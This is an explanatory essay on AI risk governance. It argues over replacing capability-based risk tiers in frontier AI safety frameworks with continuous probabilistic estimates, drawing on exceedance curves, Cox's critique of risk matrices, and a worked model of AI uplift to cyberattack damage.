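# Continuous probabilistic risk estimates as a replacement for discrete AI risk tiers

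## What does a risk tier say, and what does a risk estimate say?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many of the companies that build them publish a safety framework, which names the large-scale dangers the company tests for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets out what the company will do once a model reaches a certain level of ability. The first frameworks appeared in late 2023. By June 2025 more than a dozen developers had one, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The members' frameworks differ a good deal, but all of them require extra safeguards once a model crosses a set threshold.

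Some risk modellers want developers to report a quantity rather than a tier. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) works towards statements of the percentage chance that cyber damage will exceed a certain dollar amount in a year. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes much the same target: the probability that a system causes more than a stated level of harm within a set time.

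### Danger and risk

In safety engineering, risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, taking it from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk more broadly as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including welcome effects. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the narrower definition for frontier AI in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, because the main worry there is harm to people.

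A hazard, or source of danger, is different from a risk. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean as an example of a hazard. The same ocean poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*.

An AI model's capabilities correspond to the ocean in this example. Suppose a model can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The risk depends on who can use the model, how many of those people want to attack something, how well their targets defend themselves and how much damage a successful attack does. The developer could keep the model on its own servers for a few engineers, or publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. The model would have the same capabilities in both cases, but the risk would be different. Touzet and colleagues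 therefore treat a capability score as an input to a risk calculation, never as its output.

### Levels of ability and limits on harm

A capability threshold is a level of model ability above which a developer requires extra safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or regulator will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from US aviation: a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This rule does not specify what the aircraft can do. A risk tier is one of a few ordered categories into which a developer or regulator places a system, each with its own safeguards.

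OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical tiered scheme. It covers three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself) and has two levels in each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

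Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the upper level, Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice published on August 7, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the forthcoming model. It confirmed the designation on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. The designation depends on what Astra can do with the right tools and access, not on how likely someone is to use it in an attack or how much damage the attack would do.

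OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Before release, the company assesses how likely such harm is with its safeguards in place, but it describes the likelihood in words. It associates High biological capability with a "significantly increased likelihood" of attacks and requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. OpenAI does not state how large an increase is significant or how small the remaining risk must be. It may do so later, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises changes to the framework. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes risk estimates across the AI field as more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering, where analysts can often start from the historical failure rates of components.

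Tiers can also be defined by risk. Koessler and colleagues describe how Britain's nuclear regulator sets two thresholds for the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These thresholds create three tiers, all in units of risk. The levels in frontier AI frameworks are coarse, and they measure ability. A tier system can have either feature without the other, so an objection to one is not automatically an objection to the other.

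### Two systems with the same expected harm

Expected harm is harm averaged over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability, usually for one year. If there are *n* possible outcomes, and outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and does damage *dᵢ*, then

expected harm = *p₁d₁* + *p₂d₂* + … + *pₙdₙ*

Two hypothetical AI systems could have the same expected harm but very different risks. System A has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and otherwise causes none. System B causes $100 million of harm every year. The expected harm is $100 million a year for both, because 0.01 × $10 billion is $100 million.

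Few people would be indifferent between them. B causes steady harm that a government could budget for. A most likely causes no harm for a decade (the chance of ten harmless years in a row is about 90%), but when it does cause harm, it does as much at once as B does in a century. Nobody could tell from the average alone which system they were dealing with. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, makes the general point that an expected value does not show whether the risk comes from many scenarios with small consequences or from a few improbable ones with large consequences.

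A and B differ in their exceedance probability, the probability that harm in a given period is greater than a given amount. The probability of more than $1 billion of harm in one year is 1% for A and zero for B.

Exceedance probability has limits too. A System C with a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion harm has the same 1% chance of exceeding $1 billion as System A, although the harm would be a hundred times larger. The comparison also depends on the amount chosen, since B looks more dangerous than A if the amount is $50 million instead of $1 billion.

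| System | Harm in one year | Expected harm | Chance of more than $50 million | Chance of more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% chance of $10 billion | $100 million | 1% | 1% |
| B | $100 million for certain | $100 million | 100% | 0% |
| C | 1% chance of $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1% | 1% |

The choice of period also matters. Over eleven years, B's damage adds up to $1.1 billion, so B is certain to pass $1 billion, while A has only about a 10.5% chance of doing so.

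### The curve

An exceedance curve avoids the need to pick a single amount of harm. It plots the size of the harm on the horizontal axis and the probability that the harm will be greater than that size on the vertical axis.

Kaplan and Garrick call this a risk curve and build it from a list of scenarios. The analyst records what happens in each scenario, how likely it is and how much damage it does, then sorts the list by damage and adds up the probabilities, starting with the worst scenario. Suppose a model could cause a $10 billion harm (probability 1%), a $1 billion harm (5%) or a $100 million harm (20%), and at most one of these in a year. The chance of more than $5 billion in harm is then 1%. The chance of more than $500 million is 1% + 5% = 6%, and the chance of more than $50 million is 26%. These figures plot as a staircase that descends to the right and, with enough scenarios, approaches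 a smooth curve. When the harm is deaths, engineers call the result an FN curve. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* explains that it is usually drawn on logarithmic scales so that a wide range of scenarios fits on one page.

B's curve stays at 100% up to $100 million and then drops to zero. A's stays at 1% up to $10 billion and then drops to zero too. On linear axes, each curve encloses a rectangle. A's rectangle is a hundredth the height of B's and a hundred times as long, so the areas are equal. The area under an exceedance curve is the expected harm, so A and B have the same expected harm. A reader can calculate this average from the curve but can't recover the curve from the average.

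Kaplan and Garrick wrote that "a single number is not a big enough concept" and objected to the common formula that risk is probability *times* consequence. They preferred probability *and* consequence. Under this definition, neither A nor B is simply the bigger risk, because their curves cross. To rank them, someone has to decide how much worse one huge loss is than many small ones, which is a value judgement that modelling cannot supply.

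### Harm over a baseline

Criminals broke into computers long before AI could help them, so the total harm from cyberattacks is a poor measure of what a new model contributes. Absolute risk is the total risk with the model available, and marginal risk is the increase over a baseline without it. Risk modellers also use the term "uplift" for the increase in the number of attacks, their success rate or the damage they do when attackers have AI assistance. If the chance of a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion is 3% a year without the model and 4% with it, the absolute risk is 4% and the marginal risk is one percentage point.

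One could also call that a rise of a third, which sounds far more alarming. Koessler and colleagues advise against relative figures. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean far more extra deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. For a danger with no earlier counterpart, such as an AI system that escapes human control, the baseline is zero, so the distinction disappears.

Choosing a baseline is difficult because fixed and moving baselines both have drawbacks. OpenAI's High level for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft compares a new model with whatever is currently available, including models whose weights anyone can download. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline like Microsoft's can lead to "risk creep". If ten models are released in turn, and each adds $100 million of expected harm to a world that already contains its predecessors,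 each increase looks modest but the total is $1 billion. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it may hold back a careful developer while rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

### Chance and ignorance

System A's 1% could mean two different things. Experts might know that the yearly chance of disaster is 1%, as they would know the odds in a lottery with a hundred tickets. Or they might think two accounts of how A behaves are equally likely, one that puts the yearly chance at 0.1% and another that puts it at 1.9%. The average is 1% and the expected harm is $100 million in both cases. Further study would not change the estimate in the first case, but in the second it could show that the expected harm is really $10 million or $190 million, which would be well worth knowing before release.

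Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance about it. Touzet and colleagues argue that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic. There is little historical data, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and developers fit these systems to data instead of designing them part by part, so they have no blueprint for predicting behaviour.

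Kaplan and Garrick proposed drawing several curves. They imagined taking the same course of action many times and recording how often each level of damage occurred. The results would form a single curve showing the randomness in the outcomes. Since nobody has run this experiment, the analyst draws a family of curves to show uncertainty about the true one. For example, the analyst might draw a curve and be 90% confident that the true frequencies lie below it. Kaplan and Garrick also added a category, with its own probability, for scenarios that nobody had thought of.

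A single AI risk estimate can contain both kinds of uncertainty. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model whose benchmark score justifies 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The 90% reflects the limits of the analysts' knowledge, while the expected damage is already an average over good years and bad ones. This is different from a 90% chance of more than $1 billion of damage next year, though the two are easy to confuse.

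### The report and the trigger

The proposal to replace tiers with estimates contains two changes, and a developer could make either without the other.

One option is to replace the report that people read. A developer that now announces that a model is Critical in cybersecurity would instead publish an exceedance curve, along with the analysts' uncertainty about it. The curve would be for a stated harm, period and baseline, and for the conditions under which the developer plans to release the model. The rule for action could stay the same, with a capability threshold still determining the safeguards.

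The other change is to replace the rule that triggers action. A developer would then add safeguards or refuse to release a system based on the estimate, for instance whenever the chance of more than $1 billion of harm in a year reached 1%. That rule would stop System A and let System B through, whereas a limit on expected harm would treat them alike. A developer could adopt such a rule and still publish only a label. The rule would also still create categories, since a single risk threshold separates two tiers, as Koessler and colleagues observe, but the threshold would apply to a continuous measure of harm instead of to ability.

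Risk estimates must be much more reliable to trigger decisions than to appear in a report. Readers can discount a doubtful figure in a report, but a wrong figure used as a trigger can lead a developer to release a dangerous model or withhold a safe one. This is partly why Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that risk estimates inform decisions but not yet determine them.

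## What is lost and what is gained by sorting systems into tiers?

Suppose a regulator sorted AI systems by the expected harm they add each year. Systems below $10 million would be low risk, those from $10 million to $1 billion medium, and those above $1 billion high. A system at $11 million and another at $990 million would both be medium, although the second has ninety times the expected harm. A system at $1.01 billion would be high and face stricter rules than the one at $990 million, although no analyst could measure a difference of 2%. Someone who saw only the labels would think the $990 million system was more like the $11 million system than the $1.01 billion one.

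The top tier can hide the largest differences, because it usually has no upper limit. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a magazine summary of research by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel on the oil and gas industry, describes a scale on which every loss above $20 million counts as catastrophic. A $20 million accident falls into the same category as a $50 billion one, about what BP lost in the Macondo blowout. OpenAI's scale likewise has no level above Critical, so a model that barely qualifies gets the same label as one far beyond the threshold.

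Tiers also can't be added together, because they form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances, like places in a race. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) criticizes analysts for often numbering such categories and then doing arithmetic with the numbers. Multiplying a high likelihood, numbered 3, by a moderate impact, numbered 2, gives a risk of 6, but that result has no meaning.

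Tiers are hard to add together, which matters for AI because the public bears the combined risk from every developer's models, as Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) observe in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A regulator who knows that five models are High in cybersecurity and two are High in biology can't work out the total risk, or even which area is more dangerous. Expected harm is easier to combine. If one model's expected harm is $120 million a year and another's is $40 million, the total is $160 million, though the true total is smaller if both models help the same criminals commit the same crimes. And before adding deaths from a biological attack to dollars lost in a cyberattack, someone has to decide how many dollars a death is worth.

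Labels are also a poor guide to spending. *The Elephant in the Risk Governance Room*, published by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, gives the example of a $1 million investment that turns a red risk yellow. A manager can't tell from the colours whether the money was well spent. It would be obvious that it was if the risk were expressed as an expected loss that fell from $5 million a year to $2 million.

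### Cox on risk matrices

The best-known mathematical criticism of risk categories concerns the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Its cells are coloured, usually green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) treated the true size of a risk as likelihood times severity and examined how well the colours could match it.

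At the very least, every red hazard in a risk matrix should carry more risk than every green one. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that goes through the proof, shows that this rule prevents red and green cells from sharing an edge. If likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, the points with a risk of 0.2 form a line that passes through likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.5, and also through likelihood 0.25 and severity 0.8. Lines of equal risk like this one slope downwards, because a less likely hazard has to be more severe to carry the same risk. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so if a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, a line of equal risk would cross it at a slant. Some green points would then lie above the line and some red points below it, and those green points would carry more risk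 than those red ones. The matrix therefore needs a third colour to separate red from green.

Cox added two more rules. A small rise in likelihood and severity should never take a hazard straight from green to red, and equal risks should have the same colour as far as the grid allows. Only one three-colour scheme for a 3×3 matrix satisfies all three rules. In that scheme, the left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red and the other three cells are yellow.

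Even this matrix ranks some hazards in the wrong order. With equal divisions on each axis, a hazard with a 30% likelihood and the greatest possible severity is green, although its risk is 0.3, while a hazard with a 40% likelihood and a severity of 0.4 is yellow, although its risk is only 0.16. The problem would remain if, like Kaplan and Garrick, we refused to multiply likelihood by severity. As long as a higher likelihood can make up for a lower severity, lines of equal concern will slope downwards, so they cannot follow the horizontal and vertical edges of the cells.

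Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Counting the cells in the 3×3 matrix shows why. If hazards fall evenly across the grid, two random hazards have the same colour 43% of the time, so the matrix does not rank them. In another 44% of cases, exactly one is yellow. The matrix usually ranks these pairs correctly, but the user can't be sure. Only in the remaining 12% is one hazard red and the other green, which guarantees the right order. In a 4×4 matrix, this share is 22%. Cox's figure therefore means that a matrix seldom gives certainty, not that it gets nine comparisons in ten wrong.

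Risk tiers can do worse than chance when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's example, a 2×2 matrix in which a hazard is low risk if both its likelihood and its severity are low, high risk if both are high, and medium risk otherwise. Suppose the dividing line on each axis is 0.5, and every hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with 0.375 on both axes is rated low, with a risk (likelihood times severity) of about 0.14. One with a severity of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.15 is rated medium, with a risk of 0.09. Every medium hazard carries less risk than every low one, so a user who always deals with the medium hazards first will always be wrong, whereas someone tossing a coin would be right half the time.

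Krisper repeats a more practical example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the first would arguably rate as medium and the second as high, although the first spills 52.5 pounds a week.

According to a passage quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018), Cox thought that risk matrices could be very useful when more severe hazards are also more likely, but he suspected that more severe hazards are often less likely. That pattern is plausible for AI, where the feared harms range from everyday fraud to a single engineered pandemic.

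Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether a risk matrix would rank hazards in the wrong order, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections were much rarer (the correlation was −0.81). The low category covered a thousandfold range of risk, from 0.003 to 3 on the researchers' scale, but the matrix put no real infection in the wrong order. Errors appeared only when the researchers added invented hazards that fitted the overall trend. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with a risk of 3 was rated low. The test was fairly gentle, since none of the real infections ranked above medium. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to start discussions but should not use them to make decisions.

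Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published scientific study showing that risk matrices improve decisions. Most of the 30 oil and gas papers they examined had coloured the cells inconsistently. They also found that a small change in the category boundaries can change how the risks rank.

A scheme like OpenAI's ranks models by capability and has no axis for likelihood, so Cox's theorem about colours does not apply to it. It can still put risks in the wrong order, because a High model that anyone can download may be more dangerous than a Critical model that few people can use.

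### Who is the label for?

Different people need to act at different probabilities. Suppose criminals might use a new model to build a worm that spreads through hospital networks. A hospital could buy offline backups for $100,000 and avoid a $10 million loss if the worm struck. The backups are worth buying if the chance of the worm is above 1%, because they then prevent an average loss greater than their price. A regulator could suspend the model, which would cost its users $1 billion and prevent $20 billion of damage across the country, so its break-even chance is 5%. The developer might lose $500 million in sales by withdrawing the model and face $2 billion in lawsuits if it didn't, so on purely financial grounds it would act only above 25%. Its threshold is the highest because other people would bear most of the damage.

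Now suppose the chance is 3%. The hospital should buy the backups, and the other two should do nothing yet. If the regulator has set the threshold for "high risk" at 5%, the model is not labelled high risk, and a hospital that relied on the label would go unprotected. Lowering the threshold to 1% would help the hospital but would lead the regulator to suspend models worth keeping. All three can use the 3% estimate, even though no single threshold suits them all.

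Medicine has the same difficulty when doctors sort patients by their chance of developing a disease. *Risk Thresholds and Risk Classifications Pose Problems for Person-centred Care* (Kaltoft, Nielsen and Dowie) calls it arguably unethical to label anyone as high, moderate or low risk. Two patients with the same 8% chance of a heart attack may feel differently about taking a daily pill for life, but the label reflects the preferences of whoever chose the cut-off.

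Tiers can reasonably be defended as a trigger for an AI company's own safeguards, since they were not designed for hospitals and a single threshold may be enough for that purpose. But this defence does not justify publishing the tier without the estimate. It also leaves open whose losses the threshold should reflect, and a developer that considered only its own would set it far too high.

### The case for tiers

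Tiers help a developer commit to limits on risk. A company that sets its tiers before it trains a model will find it harder to change them once the model is finished and customers are waiting. Caputo and colleagues value tiers partly because they force developers to define unacceptable risk in advance and decide how to respond to it. A company could commit equally early to a numerical rule, such as no release if the yearly chance of $1 billion in harm is above 1%, but it would have more opportunities to cheat. A risk model has many inputs, and a company that is keen to release could get from 1.1% to 0.9% by slightly adjusting one or two of them. A capability test with a precise threshold has fewer such inputs. A vague threshold, such as OpenAI's "significantly increased likelihood", leaves at least as much room for convenient interpretation as a risk model does.

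Outsiders can also check a test result more easily, since they can run the test again, whereas nobody can observe a 1% chance of disaster. Caputo and colleagues agree that capability evaluations are relatively simple and avoid much of the uncertainty in estimating likelihood and severity. However, a test only shows the minimum that a model can do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) stresses that failing to draw out an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. It is therefore much easier to show that a model is above a threshold than below it, and a developer needs to know that the model is below the threshold before it can safely leave out the extra safeguards. OpenAI ran into this problem when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and Anthropic has also had trouble with ambiguous thresholds.

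Labels are easy to remember, and a traffic-light colour requires no knowledge of statistics, but people can still misread them. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre at Cambridge University, reports on a study that asked members of the public which of two risks was worse according to the numbers. The researchers tried a redesigned matrix with cells that grow larger as the risk increases, a shape the UK government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. People using this better design still got only 11 of 18 questions right. Experts can also disagree about categories. Krisper describes a car-safety standard that distinguishes situations that arise "a few times per year" from those that arise "once a month or more often", and asks where six times a year belongs.

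Another advantage of tiers is their stability. Estimates of rare events are noisy, and a developer can't redesign its security every time the figure moves from 3% to 4%. With tiers, such a change has no effect if the system is well inside its tier, but near a boundary it has a disproportionate one. If the line is at 1%, an estimate that varies between 0.9% and 1.1% will move the system back and forth between tiers. In the car-safety standard, one borderline score can lower a component from the strictest level to the next, which halves the development effort. Caputo and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, so that a system just below a line counts as above it. The buffer would be wider at the upper tiers and where measurements are less reliable. This protects against placing a dangerous system too low, but it also moves the effective line, and systems near the new line will have the same problem.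 Some abruptness is unavoidable however the developer reports risk, because a company either gives the public access to a model or does not.

The hardest objection to numerical estimates to answer is that nobody can defend the probabilities. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. They still want developers to adopt "good, not perfect" thresholds with margins of safety now rather than wait for better science. Cox himself has doubts about numbers in some settings. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to applying methods designed for engineered systems to terrorism, because terrorists, unlike the parts of a power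 station, can gather information and compare attacks before they choose one. People who want to misuse an AI model also look for weaknesses, so the objection applies directly to estimates of AI misuse.

*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post from the organisation SaferAI, replies that capability thresholds also contain probabilities, but hidden ones. It describes a conversation its writers have often had about ASL-3, one of Anthropic's safety levels. One person thinks the safeguards are too weak, because a certain kind of misuse could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5% and finds it acceptable, since holding back seems at least as risky. They disagree about the size of the risk and how much of it to accept, and more capability tests would not settle the second question.

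SaferAI is right that a company can't call its safeguards sufficient without some view of the remaining risk, but that view could be very vague. A company might be confident that a risk is too high without knowing whether it is 1% or 20%, and a threshold based on that judgement could be sound even though any single figure would be a guess. The better argument for writing the figure down is that others can then challenge it. SaferAI points to nuclear power, where the first risk estimates were poor but opened the methods to outside criticism, and both the estimates and the reactors improved. However, AI risk modellers have far fewer past failures to learn from.

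### Between tiers and estimates

Caputo and colleagues would keep tiers but define them by expected harm instead of ability where possible. They suggest four tiers, which might be called acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable, with each boundary defined as an X% chance of Y harm. In their illustration, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the insignificant harm and a 5% chance of the serious one would both be unacceptable. The tiers take safeguards into account, so a developer could move a system down a tier by adding them. A system could also move up a tier without changing, for instance if someone found a new way around its safeguards.

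The memo recommends this approach first for cybersecurity, where analysts have a baseline of past attacks and an established system for reporting incidents. Small AI-assisted attacks will also probably come before large ones and give some warning. Other dangers are harder to quantify. According to the memo, the possible outcomes of losing control of an AI system vary so widely that probably no one can yet estimate the severity. For such cases it proposes tiers based on scenarios. The top tier would mean that a harmful scenario could happen in full, and lower tiers would mean that only parts of it could. Tiers based on capability would be the last resort. The memo proposes sorting harms on a grid of likelihood and severity, so Cox's criticisms apply to it directly. A developer could avoid them by calculating the expected harm first and dividing that scale into tiers, but it would then lose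 the distinction between frequent small harms and rare large ones.

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace how a system could fail and to estimate how likely and how damaging each failure would be. AI assessors have too little history to justify a precise probability, so they choose a band for likelihood and another for severity, each typically spanning a factor of ten. Tables with concrete reference points help different assessors choose bands consistently. Assessors record their assumptions and uncertainties at each step, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. The method's designers prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so the method sacrifices detail on each danger to cover a wide range of them.

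Unlike a capability tier, a band is in units of risk, so assessors can calculate with it. If the chance of a harm is between 1% and 10% a year, and the damage would be between $1 billion and $10 billion, the expected harm is between $10 million and $1 billion a year. An assessor can add that range to the range for another danger. But the top of the range is a hundred times the bottom, so two dangers in the same pair of bands could still be very different. An assessor who thinks the chance is between 0.5% and 5%, which crosses the boundary at 1%, also has to pick one band or report two. Krisper notes that a single category can't express uncertainty that spans several.

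A hypothetical model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended companies shows how the reports would differ. Analysts estimate that, with the planned safeguards, the model has a 3% chance of adding $4 billion of damage in a year and will otherwise add none. The developer then improves its monitoring, which halves the chance to 1.5%. In this example, "risky" means an expected harm of $10 million to $100 million a year, and "dangerous" means $100 million to $1 billion.

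| Form of report | Before better monitoring | After better monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tier | High | High |
| Scenario tier | Middle tier: parts of the worst scenario are possible | Middle tier |
| Tier based on expected harm | Dangerous | Risky |
| Order-of-magnitude bands | 1–10% chance of $1–10 billion in damage | 1–10% chance of $1–10 billion in damage |
| Full estimate | 3% chance of more than $1 billion; expected harm $120 million | 1.5% chance of more than $1 billion; expected harm $60 million |

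The capability tier stays the same because the monitoring does not affect what the model can do. The tier based on expected harm changes, but only because the original figure was close to a threshold. If the damage had been $8 billion, the expected harm would have fallen from $240 million to $120 million and the model would have stayed in the dangerous tier. A safety buffer could also have kept it there. In either case, the developer would have halved the risk without changing the model's tier.

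If analysts can't tell a 3% chance from a 1.5% chance, the full estimate is more precise than their evidence justifies, and bands are a more honest way to report the risk. But analysts can be unsure of the overall risk and still have good evidence about a safeguard. They might not know whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 10%, yet have test results showing that new monitoring stops half of all attempts. A developer that reported only bands would then leave out the part of the analysis it had most reason to trust.

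## How is expected harm calculated from what a model can do?

No test of an AI model produces figures like the 3% chance of $4 billion in damage in the last example. A test might show that a model solved 22 of 40 hacking puzzles. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI describe six steps for turning such a score into an estimate of harm. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the factors for a world without AI, choose test results to represent a model's ability, estimate how the factors change with those results, and combine the results into one estimate. Murray and colleagues developed the method on cyberattacks, where AI already adds to the risk.

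### From a scenario to a formula

A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, took the types from published classifications where they could. For attackers, they used a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable state hackers. There were 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems. They favoured attacks that were already common and that AI would make more effective or more frequent, and ended up with nine scenarios. Four of these form two pairs, in which the same kind of attacker targets either a small organisation or a large one, so the modellers could look for signs that AI makes it feasible to attack larger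 organisations.

For each scenario, analysts estimate four factors and multiply them:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The probability of success usually needs breaking down further, because an attack has several stages and all of them have to work. For cyberattacks, the modellers took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 kinds of goal. If an attack has *k* steps, then

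probability of success = *p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₖ*

where each *p* is the chance of completing that step for an attacker who has completed the ones before it. That condition matters. Attackers who have got through two steps are probably more skilled than average, so their chance at the third is higher than it would be for attackers in general.

Suppose an attack has three steps: getting in, reaching something valuable and doing the damage. If the steps have success probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50%, an attempt succeeds 6% of the time. Some steps can be done in more than one way. The 30% for getting in could come from two independent routes that work 20% and 12.5% of the time, since an attacker who tries both fails at both with probability 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. If trying one route ruled out the other, the chance of getting in would be 20% at best.

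Analysts have to decide how finely to divide an attack into steps. Experts can estimate a narrow step more easily than a broad one, and a narrow step is easier to match with a test of a specific skill. Dividing an attack finely also helps defenders see where it is most likely to fail. But a detailed model leaves out routes that an expert judging the attack as a whole might have allowed for. Two experts may also picture different versions of the same step, in which case their combined figures don't describe any attack that could happen. Errors also multiply across steps, so an expert who is 10% too low on each of ten steps will put the overall chance of success 65% too low.

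The models also treat each step as either a success or a failure, but real attacks can partly succeed. A criminal who copies only some of a company's private files may still have enough for blackmail. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their cyber paper that a clumsy success at one step can make the next step harder or the clean-up more expensive, and that their models leave this out.

### What AI adds

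The baseline is a world in which attackers have no useful help from AI. Analysts estimate it from crime statistics, case studies and security companies' reports, and ask a specialist to review the figures. The evidence is patchy because victims often keep attacks quiet and attackers rarely publicise their failures. The evidence will probably get worse, since participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop expected attacks without AI to become harder to observe as criminals build AI into their ordinary work.

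In the invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year. Of these 2,000 attempts, 120 (6%) succeed. Each success does $250,000 of damage, so the baseline damage is $30 million a year.

Analysts then need a measure of AI ability that they can connect to the four factors. Murray and colleagues call this a key risk indicator and use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI would be more direct evidence, but they are expensive and apply only to the model tested. Anyone can run a benchmark cheaply on each new model. The cyber paper uses Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

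The modellers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five that cover the range. They then use a structured procedure to ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could reliably solve a given task but nothing harder. The experts might put an attack's chance of success at 8% if the model can solve only the easiest of the five tasks, 12% if it can solve up to the middle one, and 20% if it can solve all five. Analysts can draw a curve through these points. When a developer finishes a new model, they run the benchmark and read the chance of success off the curve, without consulting the experts again.

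Models don't always solve tasks in the ranked order, however, so a model that fails an easy task and passes a hard one has no obvious place on the curve. Several of the nine scenarios depend on the ability to deceive people, which neither benchmark tests, so the experts had to guess at it from technical skill. The curve also stops at the hardest task. Scores on Cybench rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Once models can solve every task, a model that barely does so gets the same score as one that is far more capable, just as both would fall into a top tier with no upper limit.

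Suppose the new model in the example can solve the middle task. The experts' curves then give these figures:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 12.5% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 27.7% |
| Chance of success | 6% | 12% | 2 | 47.4% |
| Harm per success | $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 | 12.5% |
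| Expected harm per year | $30 million | $129.6 million | 4.32 | 100% |

With AI, attackers make 3,600 attempts a year, of which 432 succeed. The marginal risk, meaning the expected harm that AI adds, is $99.6 million a year. No single factor more than doubles, but the factors multiply, so together they raise the harm more than fourfold. The chance of success doubles in the same way, through modest increases at each of three steps. If AI raises the chances of completing them from 30%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 60%, the overall chance goes from 6% to 12%.

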